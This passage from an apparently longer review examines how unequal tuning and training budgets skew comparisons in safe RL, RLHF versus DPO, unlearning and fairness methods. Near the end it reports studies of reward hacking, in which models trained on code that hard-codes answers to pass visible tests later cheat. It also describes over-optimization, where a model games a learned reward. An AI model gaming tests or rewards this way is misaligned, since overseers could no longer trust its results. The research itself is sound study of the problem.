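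Some of these wins depend on very small differences in cost. On Point Push with a limit of 25, the ordinary rule failed with an average cost of 25.35 and a standard deviation of 2.37 across the ten seeds. The standard error is about 0.75, so the agent's true average cost could easily be below 25. Other failures are clearer, such as PID control's average cost of 27 on Point Goal with a limit of 10.

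More tuning might have prevented some of the failures. Spoor and colleagues tested only one configuration each of the ordinary rule and PID control, and they acknowledge this limitation for PID. They set the strength of PID's response to the current excess to 0.0001, while SafePO used 0.1, so two baselines with the same name differed a thousandfold in this setting. They tuned the fixed approach more, choosing its value from a sweep of 25, yet it won only twice. The study shows that a result at one limit is weak evidence about another, but it does not rule out that a well-tuned version of one rule would win at most limits.

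### Step budgets in the main benchmarks

Training budgets in safe RL have grown quickly, mainly because simulators have become faster. The full CRAX evaluation took two weeks on a single chip. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that the same number of steps would have taken close to a year in Safety-Gymnasium.

| Benchmark or study | Steps per run | Seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | 10 million for the simpler robots, 100 million for the four-legged one | 3 |
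| OmniSafe case study | 10 million | 5 |
| Spoor and colleagues | 35 million | 10 |
| CRAX, main evaluation | 500 million | 10 |

The longest budget in the table is 50 times the shortest, so a baseline score copied from an older benchmark may come from a badly undertrained agent. The tasks also differ, even when they have similar names. Tomilin and colleagues adapted tasks from Safety-Gymnasium and made most of them harder because their agents could train for longer. They warn against comparing scores between the two benchmarks.

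The same number of training steps can be enough in one simulator and too few in another, even when the tasks are nearly identical. Tomilin and colleagues used PPO-Lagrangian to train a four-legged robot to obey a speed limit in CRAX and in Safety-Gymnasium. Reward leveled off after about 1 million steps in CRAX and 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium. They attribute the gap to differences in the physics and in the PPO code.

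Steps are an even poorer measure of training when methods use their data differently. On-policy algorithms such as PPO learn from recent experience and then discard it, while off-policy algorithms such as SAC store experience and learn from it repeatedly. OmniSafe's *Off-Policy Algorithms* sets a default of 1 million steps for its off-policy benchmark, a tenth of the number in the library's on-policy case study. Such a difference can be reasonable, but it makes a direct comparison of cost during training hard to interpret, because one agent has had ten times as many steps in which to act unsafely.

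In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO and SAC for 500 million steps each. SAC reused each piece of experience 16 times on average and took 41 minutes on a task that PPO finished in 13. With a Lagrangian penalty added to both, neither was better overall. The SAC version scored 4,988 on one humanoid task, compared with 2,719 for the PPO version, but the PPO version led on two of the other three tasks. If the comparison had matched computing time instead of steps, SAC would have had only about a third as many steps as PPO.

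The best budget also depends on what a developer needs. In CRAX, P3O learned faster than both the ordinary and the PID version of PPO-Lagrangian on five of eight tasks, so a short comparison would tend to favor it on reward. But during training it exceeded the cost limit by more than the other methods did on five of the eight. Such violations matter little when all the training takes place in a simulator but a great deal when a physical robot has to learn among people.

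## Unequal budgets in training language models on preferences

PPO, the algorithm behind several safe RL baselines, is also the usual choice for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to make chatbots helpful and harmless. The main alternative is direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023. Studies differ on which works better, partly because researchers did not tune the two methods equally carefully.

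### How RLHF and DPO work

RLHF and DPO both learn from preference data: pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model has marked as better. In RLHF, the reward model gives each answer a score r, and developers fit the scores so that the probability of a judge preferring answer w to answer l is

P(w beats l) = σ(r(w) − r(l))

Here σ is the logistic function, which converts a lead in score into a probability. A lead of 0 gives 50 percent, and a lead of 2.2 gives 90 percent. PPO then trains the language model on answers that it writes itself, to maximize the average of

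r(y) − β log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where π(y) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y, and π₀(y) is the probability under the starting model. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model has moved from its starting point. The coefficient β sets the penalty for moving.

DPO reaches the same goal without a separate reward model. The best possible solution to the problem above gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β). Solving for r shows that the score equals β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) plus a constant that is the same for every answer to a prompt. If we put this into the formula for P, the constant cancels, and the loss for one pair of answers is

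L = −log σ(β [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))])

The bracket measures how far training has shifted the odds toward the preferred answer. For σ to reach 90 percent, the bracket must be about 22 if β is 0.1 and about 220 if β is 0.01. Training with a smaller β therefore tends to move the model further from its starting point.

DPO trains a language model on a fixed set of answers. With PPO, the model generates new answers throughout training, which takes up most of PPO's training time. One epoch of PPO is therefore not equivalent to one epoch of DPO.

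### PPO against DPO

Soon after its release, DPO produced many of the best results on academic benchmarks, while the developers of ChatGPT and Claude relied on reinforcement learning. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) investigated whether researchers had been running PPO badly. It started with a plain version of PPO and added three refinements: rescaling the training signal within each batch, using larger batches, and slowly updating the reference model π₀ toward the model in training.

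The table shows how many introductory programming problems a model with 34 billion parameters solved within five attempts. Iterative DPO is a version of DPO that trains the model on answers it wrote itself.

| Training method | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.6% |
| Iterative DPO | 34.2% |
| Plain PPO | 18.0% |
| PPO with rescaling | 38.1% |
| PPO with rescaling and larger batches | 42.3% |
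| PPO with all three refinements | 44.4% |

Plain PPO trailed iterative DPO by 16 points, while the refined version led it by 10. Tuning mattered much less for dialogue. On HH-RLHF, a set of human judgments about helpful and harmless answers, plain PPO scored 0.706 on an independent reward model, compared with 0.678 for iterative DPO and 0.611 for DPO, and the refinements raised PPO's score by only 0.012.

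GPT-4 compared the refined PPO model's answers with the DPO model's on 100 dialogue prompts. It rated PPO's answer better on 42 prompts and DPO's better on 30, with 28 ties. Chance could explain a lead of that size, although human judges favored PPO by a similar margin.

Xu and colleagues tuned DPO less than PPO. They fixed DPO's learning rate and β and searched only over batch size, apart from a separate check of three β values. The stopping rules also differed. On dialogue, they trained DPO for two epochs and PPO for five, keeping the PPO checkpoint with the highest validation reward. On programming tasks, they trained DPO for one epoch and PPO for up to 16, again keeping the best PPO checkpoint.

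This difference matters most on CodeContests, a harder programming benchmark. The starting model solved 15.2 percent of problems, PPO raised this to 22.4 percent, and DPO lowered it to zero. If the best-checkpoint rule had also applied to DPO, with the starting model as one of the candidates, DPO would have scored about 15 percent. PPO would still have scored higher, but by 7 points instead of 22.

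### How PPO and DPO compare on safety

Xu and colleagues also measured harmlessness, using preference data with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. In the table, the safety rate is the share of answers that an evaluation model judged safe. Helpfulness is scored relative to Beaver, a released chatbot, so a negative number means the model was less helpful than Beaver.

| Training of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters | Safety rate | Helpfulness |
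|---|---|---|
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after extra training on safe answers | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| Same, without pairs of two unsafe answers | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| Same, also without pairs of two safe answers | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, fourth round | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after extra training on safe answers | 99.6% | 4.47 |

A paper that used the first version of DPO as its baseline would report that PPO is 44 points safer. PPO has no safety advantage over iterative DPO, which generates new answers and ranks them with a reward model, and so has much the same resources as PPO. PPO is still more helpful than iterative DPO, and it reached a high safety rate without any of the corrections that DPO needed.

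The choice of training data also affects the result. For their main results, Xu and colleagues compared PPO trained on the full data with DPO trained on the most heavily filtered data. Each method got the data on which it was safest, apart from DPO's iterative version. When trained on the filtered data, PPO had a safety rate of 94.9 percent and a helpfulness score of −8.04, both worse than DPO's. It often refused to answer, because the filtered data rewarded only safety.

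PPO had a smaller lead in a broader comparison. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter model on five preference datasets, using the same labeled examples for DPO and PPO. PPO scored 0.7 points higher on average across 11 benchmarks. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 2.3 points higher in safety, but 2.5 points lower in truthfulness.

Nearly all of the safety gain came from one dataset.

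| Preference data | Safety, DPO | Safety, PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 92.0 | 92.6 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 67.3 | 79.4 | 12.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 93.4 | 92.8 | −0.6 |
| Nectar | 93.3 | 92.6 | −0.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 91.9 | 91.8 | −0.1 |

Without Chatbot Arena, PPO would trail DPO in safety by an average of 0.2 points. The starting model scored 91.8, so both methods made it much less safe when trained on the Chatbot Arena data. Ivison and colleagues suggest that the volunteers who judged the answers tend to prefer more toxic ones. Unequal training may also have contributed to the gap between the methods. DPO made three passes over the data and PPO only one, so DPO had more chances to learn the harmful preferences. The study did not test this explanation.

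Ivison and colleagues tuned both methods in pilot experiments. For DPO, they tried three values of β and three learning rates, and a β of 0.01 worked best. Xu and colleagues had used 0.1 and tested nothing below 0.05, so their DPO baseline may have been under-tuned. The pilot experiments do not prove this, because the best β can differ between models and datasets.

Training on UltraFeedback took 9 hours with DPO and about three days with PPO. Ivison and colleagues also tested a faster version of PPO that generated answers in larger batches. It took 12 hours and averaged 61.1, almost the same as DPO's 61.0. Most of PPO's advantage on this dataset therefore disappears when the training times are similar. Chance may also have affected the results, because the standard PPO setup scored 62.2 in one part of the study and 61.7 in another, a difference nearly as large as PPO's average lead.

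PPO can also benefit from a larger reward model, whereas DPO does not use one. With a reward model of 70 billion parameters instead of 13 billion, the PPO-trained model reached 62.8. A developer with ample computing power may reasonably prefer PPO for this reason, but the extra 0.6 points come from the larger reward model and not from the algorithm alone.

### DPO's successors under common tuning

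Researchers have proposed dozens of changes to the DPO loss, usually with evidence that the new version beats the original. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared DPO with seven alternatives after searching at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. They concluded that many of the previously reported advantages disappeared.

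A Llama model with 8 billion parameters was evaluated on ArenaHard, a benchmark in which a language model judges answers to difficult prompts. Pairwise methods learn from the difference between two answers' scores, while pointwise methods push each answer's score up or down separately.

| Pairwise method | Win rate | Pointwise method | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5% | APO-Zero | 17.3% |
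| ORPO | 20.9% | Cal-DPO | 15.2% |
| IPO | 19.1% | NCA | 15.1% |
| DPO | 19.0% | ASFT | 13.5% |

The confidence intervals extend about 2 points in each direction, so the data do not clearly separate DPO from the three methods above it. The gap between pairwise and pointwise methods is more reliable. Every pairwise method also beat every pointwise method on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, but the two groups were hard to tell apart on a smaller Llama model. Equal tuning therefore removed some differences between methods but left others.

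The order of training stages mattered as much as the loss function. ORPO's developers designed it to learn from sample answers and preferences at the same time. Trained this way, it had a win rate of 14.8 percent on AlpacaEval 2, another benchmark with a model as judge, compared with 23.4 percent for DPO. When Gorbatovski and colleagues trained the model on sample answers first and then applied only the preference part of ORPO, its win rate rose to 24.1 percent, effectively tying DPO. However, this change arguably removes ORPO's main attraction, needing only one stage.

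A missing hyperparameter can have an even larger effect. The original ASFT loss has no adjustable β. After Gorbatovski and colleagues added one and tuned it, ASFT's win rate on summaries of Reddit posts rose by 43 points to 87 percent. The other seven methods scored between 90 and 93 percent on the same task, so the change closed most of the gap.

A replication on mathematical problems reached a similar conclusion with less tuning. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) tested 19 variants of DPO on a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, using five seeds each. After correction for the number of comparisons, none was significantly better than DPO. This does not show that they are all equivalent, since ORPO scored 4.1 points higher than DPO, a difference that would have been significant without the correction.

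The only significant difference was that SimPO scored lower than DPO, at 38.2 percent against 49.8. SimPO takes the difference between the two answers' average log probabilities per token, multiplies it by β, and trains the model to bring the result to at least γ, so the target for the difference is γ/β. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, which gives a target of 5. This requires the preferred answer's tokens to be about 148 times as probable, on geometric average, as the rejected answer's. Liao, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization*, used reference values of β = 2.0 and γ = 1.0 for SimPO, which gives a target of 0.5, or a ratio of 1.6.

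Li gave DPO and SimPO the same β, but β means something different in SimPO, which averages over tokens. SimPO may therefore have lost because of its settings. Li thinks tuning is unlikely to change the overall conclusion about the variants. With the same settings on a 7-billion-parameter model, SimPO came first with 85.8 percent, ahead of DPO's 83.9 percent, so the settings were not bad for every model. Li attributes the reversal to model size and finds that the larger model trained with SimPO was especially good at putting answers in the required format.

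These comparisons measured general quality or mathematical ability, not refusal of harmful requests. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026), which proposes a variant of DPO for safety, reports that both the variant and standard DPO are highly sensitive to the learning rate. A safety comparison at a single shared learning rate could therefore favor either method.

### How DPO's best settings change

The most detailed evidence on DPO's tuning comes from *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, published in October 2026. Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues trained five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with many combinations of learning rate and β. They scored the results on four chat benchmarks and seven tests with fixed answers, such as mathematics and science questions.

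For the model with 4 billion parameters, the best and worst configurations were about 295 points apart on the Elo scale, which is used to rate chess players. With that gap, the best version would win about 84.5 percent of direct comparisons with the worst, even though both used DPO on the same data. DPO improved on the starting model by only 176 points, and the worst configurations scored below the starting model. A new method that had no effect could therefore appear to beat a badly configured DPO baseline.

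The best learning rate for chat rose from the smallest model to the second smallest, then fell as the models grew further. Mahadik and colleagues warn against using this trend to predict settings for other models. They ranked the same nine configurations at every size. The rankings were broadly similar within the two smallest models and within the three largest, but tended to reverse between the two groups. The best configuration for the 1.7-billion-parameter model had the worst average across all benchmarks of the nine when used on the 4-billion-parameter model.

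Settings also failed to carry over between datasets. The middle column below shows the loss from picking the best configuration on one preference dataset, Dolci, and using it on another, UltraFeedback. A loss of 0 means the configuration is also the best on UltraFeedback, and 1 means it is the worst of the nine. The last column shows how closely the ranking after about 30 percent of training on Dolci matched the final ranking, with 1 being perfect agreement.

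| Model size (parameters) | Loss from changing dataset | Agreement of early and final rankings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| 4 billion | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| 8 billion | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| 14 billion | 1.00 | 0.63 |

For the two largest models, the best settings on Dolci were the worst on UltraFeedback. Researchers who tune their own method on the model and data they are testing, but copy the baseline's settings from a paper that used others, may therefore give the baseline nearly the worst settings available. The last column suggests that they could tune the baseline with less compute by running several configurations for a third of the usual length and finishing only the promising ones. This works less well for larger models, because more of the ranking changes late in training.

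Mahadik and colleagues ran each configuration with only one seed, so luck explains some of the differences. They tested only one pair of datasets, and most of the evidence comes from a single family of models. None of their benchmarks was designed to measure refusal of harmful requests, so the best settings for safety could differ from the ones they found. Even among their benchmarks, the best learning rate for chat on the 4-billion-parameter model was a fifth of the best rate for the tests with fixed answers.

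### Why validation loss is a poor guide

Researchers often choose a configuration by its loss on held-out preference data, since this takes little compute to measure. In the study by Mahadik and colleagues, the configuration with the lowest validation loss was on average about halfway between the best and the worst on the combined benchmarks. For the smallest model, it was the worst on chat.

One reason is that β appears in the loss itself. Suppose training has shifted the log odds toward a preferred answer by 22. For the same model, the loss on that pair is 0.11 if β is 0.1 but 0.59 if β is 0.01, so comparing losses across values of β is misleading. Even when β was fixed, a lower loss went with benchmark results that ranged from clearly better to clearly worse, depending on the model.

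Liao and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they trained a Mistral model with different values of β. The training curves and validation results looked alike, but scores on a chat benchmark varied sharply. A β of 0.01 did relatively well, while some other values left the model worse than before training. Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (*SimPER*, 2025) found that SimPO's scores also depend strongly on γ, and that the effect differs between models. Both teams were proposing methods that need less tuning, so they had an interest in showing that existing methods need a lot.

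The loss can be just as misleading about safety. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026) describes three failed attempts to use DPO to stop a Brazilian Portuguese model from complying with harmful requests. In one, the training measurements were nearly perfect, but the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests. With so few requests, the true refusal rate could be as high as about 17 percent, far below what the training measurements suggested. A team that checked only those measurements would conclude that its DPO baseline was fully trained, and might credit a new method with an improvement that a better DPO configuration could have achieved.

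### Over-optimization and the choice of checkpoint

A reward model approximates what people want. Suppose it slightly overrates long answers. Early in training, the language model earns a higher reward mainly by giving better answers. Once the easy improvements run out, it can keep raising the reward by making its answers longer, even if they become less useful. When the learned reward keeps rising while the true quality falls, this is called over-optimization.

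Ivison and colleagues looked for this effect by training their best PPO model for three epochs instead of one. Its score on AlpacaEval 2 kept improving, but its ability to follow precise instructions peaked after about half an epoch, and its score on grade-school mathematics peaked after one. The reward model had learned from GPT-4's preferences, and GPT-4 was also the judge for AlpacaEval, so that benchmark resembled the learned reward more closely than the other two did. A researcher who chose a checkpoint by AlpacaEval score would train at least six times as long as one who chose by instruction following.

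Weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting model had a similar effect. With the smaller reward model, the average score across all benchmarks fell sharply, but AlpacaEval scores were highest at the weakest penalty tested. Weakening the penalty did less harm with the larger reward model, which agrees with earlier research that found larger reward models harder to over-optimize.

DPO has no separate reward model, but it can still fail in a similar way. Xu and colleagues give an example with three possible answers. The starting model gives A and B with equal probability and never gives C, and the preference data contain only the judgment that A is better than B. The DPO loss is at its minimum whenever the probability of B is zero. A model that gives A 10 percent of the time and C 90 percent of the time therefore minimizes the loss, although nobody has judged C. PPO would not produce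 this model, because it places an infinite penalty on answers that the starting model never gives. Real language models give every answer some probability, so the difference between DPO and PPO is less absolute in practice.

Over-optimization makes it hard to choose a fair point of comparison. Suppose method A changes the model quickly and method B changes it slowly. The distances in the table are KL divergences from the starting model, and quality is the score human judges would give.

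| Steps | A: distance | A: quality | B: distance | B: quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 63 | 5 | 60 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 69 | 10 | 65 |
| 1,500 | 30 | 72 | 15 | 68 |
| 2,000 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 70 |

A leads by 4 points after 1,000 steps but trails by 5 after 2,000. B leads by 2 points when both methods are at a distance of 10, and by 1 point when both are at 20. At their best checkpoints, A scores 72 and B scores 70.

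Comparing methods at equal steps suits a developer with a fixed training schedule, provided that the steps take about the same compute. Comparing them at equal distance from the starting model suits a developer who wants to preserve that model's other abilities, since it shows which method achieves more with a given amount of change. Comparing the best checkpoints shows what each method can achieve, but only if the developer can measure true quality well enough to find them. If A's developer chose a checkpoint by the learned reward, which might still be rising at step 2,000, the comparison would be 65 to 70 and B would win.

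Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted quality against distance for their 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Pairwise methods reached higher quality than pointwise ones, but the confidence intervals overlapped, so this comparison is weaker evidence of a difference between the groups than their peak scores are.

*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) chooses settings and checkpoints for both PPO and DPO by how often a model's answers beat the starting model's on held-out prompts, without using the final test scores. Using the same rule for both methods avoids the unequal stopping in the study by Xu and colleagues. For a safety comparison, the held-out prompts would also have to include harmful requests, since a model can win more comparisons on ordinary questions while becoming less likely to refuse dangerous ones.

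## Comparing methods at equal usefulness instead of equal training

When two methods are trained for the same number of steps, the one that learns more slowly may look safer only because it is undertrained. Researchers can instead compare the methods at the same level of usefulness, however much training each needs to reach it.

### Two points on one trade-off curve

Suppose a developer has a chatbot that refuses nearly all harmful requests but programs badly, and trains it on programming problems. As its programming improves, it refuses harmful requests less reliably. Safety and usefulness are each scored out of 100. Training methods A and B lose the same amount of safety for each gain in usefulness, but A needs twice as many steps as B to reach the same usefulness.

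| Steps | A: usefulness | A: safety | B: usefulness | B: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | 94 | 60 | 88 |
| 1,000 | 60 | 88 | 80 | 70 |
| 2,000 | 80 | 70 | 85 | 64 |

A and B differ only in speed. B is faster, so a developer can get A's 1,000-step result from B by stopping at step 500. Researchers who trained both for 1,000 steps and published only the safety scores would still report A ahead by 18 points.

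In the same example, a third method, C, reaches a usefulness of 70 and a safety of 86 after 1,000 steps. A and B have a safety of about 80 when their usefulness is 70, so C is about 6 points safer than either at the same usefulness. C is the only method that improves the trade-off, but ranking by safety alone at step 1,000 puts A first with 88, C second with 86 and B last with 70. A ranks above C only because it has learned less by that step.

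To see the trade-off, researchers can plot safety against usefulness for many checkpoints, or for many strengths of a safety penalty, as Spoor and colleagues did for reward and cost in safe RL. The Pareto frontier is the set of models that no other model beats on one score without doing worse on the other. If one method's frontier lies above another's everywhere, that method is safer at every level of usefulness. If the frontiers cross, the better method depends on how useful a developer needs the model to be.

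### Fairness methods with equal models and equal constraints

Many classifiers make more mistakes about some groups of people than others. A lending model might wrongly reject reliable borrowers more often in one ethnic group than another. A simple remedy from 2016, called postprocessing, leaves the trained model unchanged and sets a separate acceptance threshold for each group. Hundreds of later papers claimed to improve on it by changing the training data or procedure.

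Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, found two confounds in comparisons of fairness methods. First, the methods used different underlying models, so a new method could win because its model was more accurate to begin with. Second, some methods enforced fairness more strictly than others. Cruz and Hardt measure unfairness as the largest gap between any two groups in either the false positive rate or the true positive rate, and a constraint r limits this gap to at most r. Researchers typically applied postprocessing with r = 0, while many newer methods only came close to equality. The newer methods therefore had an easier task, because a looser constraint lets a classifier keep more of its accuracy.

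Cruz and Hardt removed the second confound by working out how to postprocess a model to any value of r. To remove the first, they introduced "unprocessing", which keeps the risk scores of a model trained with a fairness method but resets the group thresholds to maximize accuracy, ignoring fairness. This shows how accurate the underlying model is, and they can then postprocess it like any other.

They tested 20 algorithms: four standard types of model on their own, and 16 pairings of a model with one of five fairness methods. They trained each algorithm with 50 random configurations, producing 1,000 models for each of 11 evaluation tasks on six datasets, most of them from US census surveys. For each task, they unprocessed all the models, picked the most accurate one on validation data, and postprocessed that single model to a range of values of r.

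In every task, the postprocessed model matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. Hardt had co-written the 2016 paper on postprocessing, so he had an interest in this result, but the pair released their code and detailed results for others to check.

On three of the five main census tasks, a fairness method produced the most accurate model, so these methods did help by providing better risk scores. Extra computing may have contributed, since one fairness method took about ten times as long to train as the standard model it modified. On the other two tasks, the most accurate model was a standard one, so postprocessing did as well there without a fairness method.

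Cruz and Hardt tested only tabular data, where standard methods already predict about as well as the data allow. In theory, postprocessing a nearly optimal predictor gives a nearly optimal fair one. They did not test images or text, where the underlying models may be further from optimal.

### When to stop unlearning

Unlearning means removing chosen knowledge from a trained language model, such as private details or information that could help someone build a weapon. Developers want the model to keep everything else. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training in reverse, so each step makes the targeted text less likely. It has no natural stopping point, because a model can always get worse at predicting a text. Running it for too long makes the model forget the targeted facts but also ruins the rest of the model.

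Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, compared several unlearning methods on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about invented authors. They measured knowledge by extraction strength, which depends on how much of an answer a model must see before it can complete the rest correctly. A model that needs the first 3 words of a 10-word answer scores about 0.7.

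To compare the methods at equal retained ability, they blended each unlearned model with the original:

blended parameters = (1 − α) × original + α × unlearned

Setting α = 0 gives the original model, and α = 1 gives the fully unlearned one. They searched for the largest α that kept a set share of the original score on other knowledge, then compared how much of the targeted knowledge was left. Adjusting α takes less compute than repeating the unlearning with new hyperparameters, and it changes the model more smoothly.

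The table gives extraction strengths for a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model trained to forget 5 percent of the data. The original model scored 0.83 on the other knowledge and 0.77 on the targeted knowledge. KL is gradient ascent with a penalty for changing the model's answers to other questions. NPO adapts DPO to use only rejected answers, and RMU scrambles the model's internal representation of the targeted text.

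| Method | Other knowledge, before blending | Targeted knowledge, before blending | Other knowledge, after blending | Targeted knowledge, after blending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.40 |
| KL | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.72 | 0.10 |
| NPO | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.72 | 0.11 |

Before blending, the first three methods tie for the most removed, and NPO removes the least. After blending, NPO is nearly level with KL at the top, and gradient ascent has removed almost nothing. The blended models are not perfectly matched, because three of the four fall slightly short of the target of 90 percent of the original score, or about 0.74. That mismatch is far too small to explain the gap between 0.70 and 0.10.

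The ranking also depends on the model and on the wording of the questions. On a smaller model, Phi-1.5, blended gradient ascent removed more of the same 5 percent than any of the other five methods. But on paraphrased questions and answers, it barely lowered the model's score on the targeted knowledge, from 0.237 to 0.235. Wang and colleagues suspect that it suppressed the exact wording but left the knowledge in the model.

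All the methods ran for five epochs, which did not suit them equally well. Under gradient ascent, extraction strength fell to zero early in the run while the loss on the targeted text kept growing, so the later steps only did damage. NPO's updates shrank to almost nothing soon after the first epoch, so its training effectively ended there, possibly too soon. With a tuned stopping point, KL left 0.02 of the targeted knowledge instead of 0.10 and preserved more of everything else.

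### When more forgetting is worse

Wang and colleagues' calibration treats the method that removes the most as the best when retained ability is equal. In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) instead base their privacy score on how closely an unlearned model resembles one that never saw the targeted data. They do so because unusually poor predictions of a person's records can be enough to reveal that the model was once trained on them.

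They tuned eight methods on TOFU and gave each one 27 trials, although the search ranges they list give only 20 combinations for GradDiff and 24 for SimNPO. GradDiff combines gradient ascent on the targeted data with ordinary training on the rest, and SimNPO is a simplified NPO. The overall score is a harmonic mean, which is low if any of its parts is low. The table ranks the same models with and without the privacy score.

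| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness | Rank with privacy | Rank without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 1 | 6 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 2 | 5 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 3 | 7 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 8 | 1 |
| Never trained on the data | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | – | – |

GradDiff moves from last place to first when the score excludes privacy. Unlearning is supposed to imitate a model that never saw the data, but GradDiff goes well past that goal, with a forgetting score three times as high as that model's. The harmonic mean without privacy is 0.87 for GradDiff and would be only about 0.47 for the model that never saw the data.

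The tuning may have made this worse. Dorna and colleagues chose each method's configuration by forgetting and usefulness alone, because a developer would not normally have a never-trained model to compare against. That rule favors configurations that overshoot, and GradDiff might have scored better on privacy with a gentler configuration. They conclude that developers need a way to detect when a model has returned to its default state and to stop unlearning at that point.

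They also object that Wang and colleagues measure both forgetting and usefulness with extraction strength, which leaves out privacy and the fluency of the model's answers. Yet extraction strength ranked as the most reliable measure overall in their own tests of 12 measures.

### Safety benchmarks that reward general ability

A safety benchmark may also partly measure general ability, which can favor the method with the larger training budget. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested how common this is. They used the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning to find the dimension along which the models differed most, which accounted for 71 percent of the variation. A model's position on this dimension is its capability score. They then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched the rankings by capability score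 and by training compute. In the table, 1 means the two rankings are the same, −1 means one is the reverse of the other, and a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions on long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ETHICS | Everyday moral judgments | 0.82 | 0.82 |
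| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| GCG | Resistance to automatically generated attacks | −0.28 | −0.09 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating a user's preferred answer | −0.67 | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons | −0.88 | −0.91 |

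For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely tied to general ability and compute. On these benchmarks, a safety method that comes with extra training could win because the model became more capable. On the last two benchmarks in the table, an undertrained model may instead look safer because it knows less.

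These correlations are across models that differ in size and training data as well as compute, so they do not show how much another thousand steps of fine-tuning would change a model's score. The models also date from 2024 or earlier, and the pattern may be different for current ones.

The choice of formula can determine whether a benchmark rewards ability. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 percent of the time when it claims 70 percent confidence. The Brier score is a common measure on which lower is better. For a model that always claims the same confidence, it equals the squared calibration error plus p(1 − p), where p is the share of correct answers. A model that always claims 60 percent confidence and is right 60 percent of the time has no calibration error but scores 0.24, while one that always claims 80 percent and is right 90 percent of the time scores 0.10.

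First model: 0² + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24

Second model: 0.1² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.10

The second model has the better Brier score, although only the first is perfectly calibrated. Across the chat models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.96 with the Brier score but 0.20 with a measure of calibration error alone.

Testing every safety method on the same starting model would avoid much of the problem. Ren and colleagues doubt that a norm of doing this would last, because a popular benchmark creates pressure to raise scores by any means, including using a more capable model. They prefer benchmarks designed to control for ability. Even with a shared starting model, the amount of fine-tuning could still differ between methods.

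### Does inoculation prompting remove a trait?

Training examples often teach a useful skill and a bad habit together. In inoculation prompting, developers add an instruction asking for the bad habit to the training prompts, then use the model without that instruction. They hope the model will connect the habit with the instruction and not adopt it in general.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tried this in four settings. In one, they trained a model on programming solutions that passed the visible test by hard-coding the answer. When the training examples included an instruction to cheat, the trained model later cheated less and solved more problems correctly than a model trained on the same examples without the instruction. With two of the four instructions, the model also solved more problems than before training, although every training example was a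 cheat. Across the four settings, they found that the technique reduced the unwanted behavior without substantially reducing the wanted skill.

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, give another explanation for part of the effect. A model that sees the same instruction in every training prompt may associate everything it learns with that instruction, including the wanted skill. When the instruction is missing at test time, the model behaves as if it had learned less of both the wanted skill and the bad trait. This would look like a success in a table that reports only the bad trait.

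They repeated seven experiments from the two original papers on the technique. In one, they trained models to answer in French and in capital letters, and tried to suppress only the capitals. A single fixed instruction suppressed nearly all of the French as well. When they used many rephrasings of the instruction, so that the model could not rely on one exact wording, the models answered in French again but still avoided capitals. In most of the other experiments, however, rephrasing brought back the bad trait too. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), a study of several protective training methods, likewise reports that a smaller set of instructions protects better.

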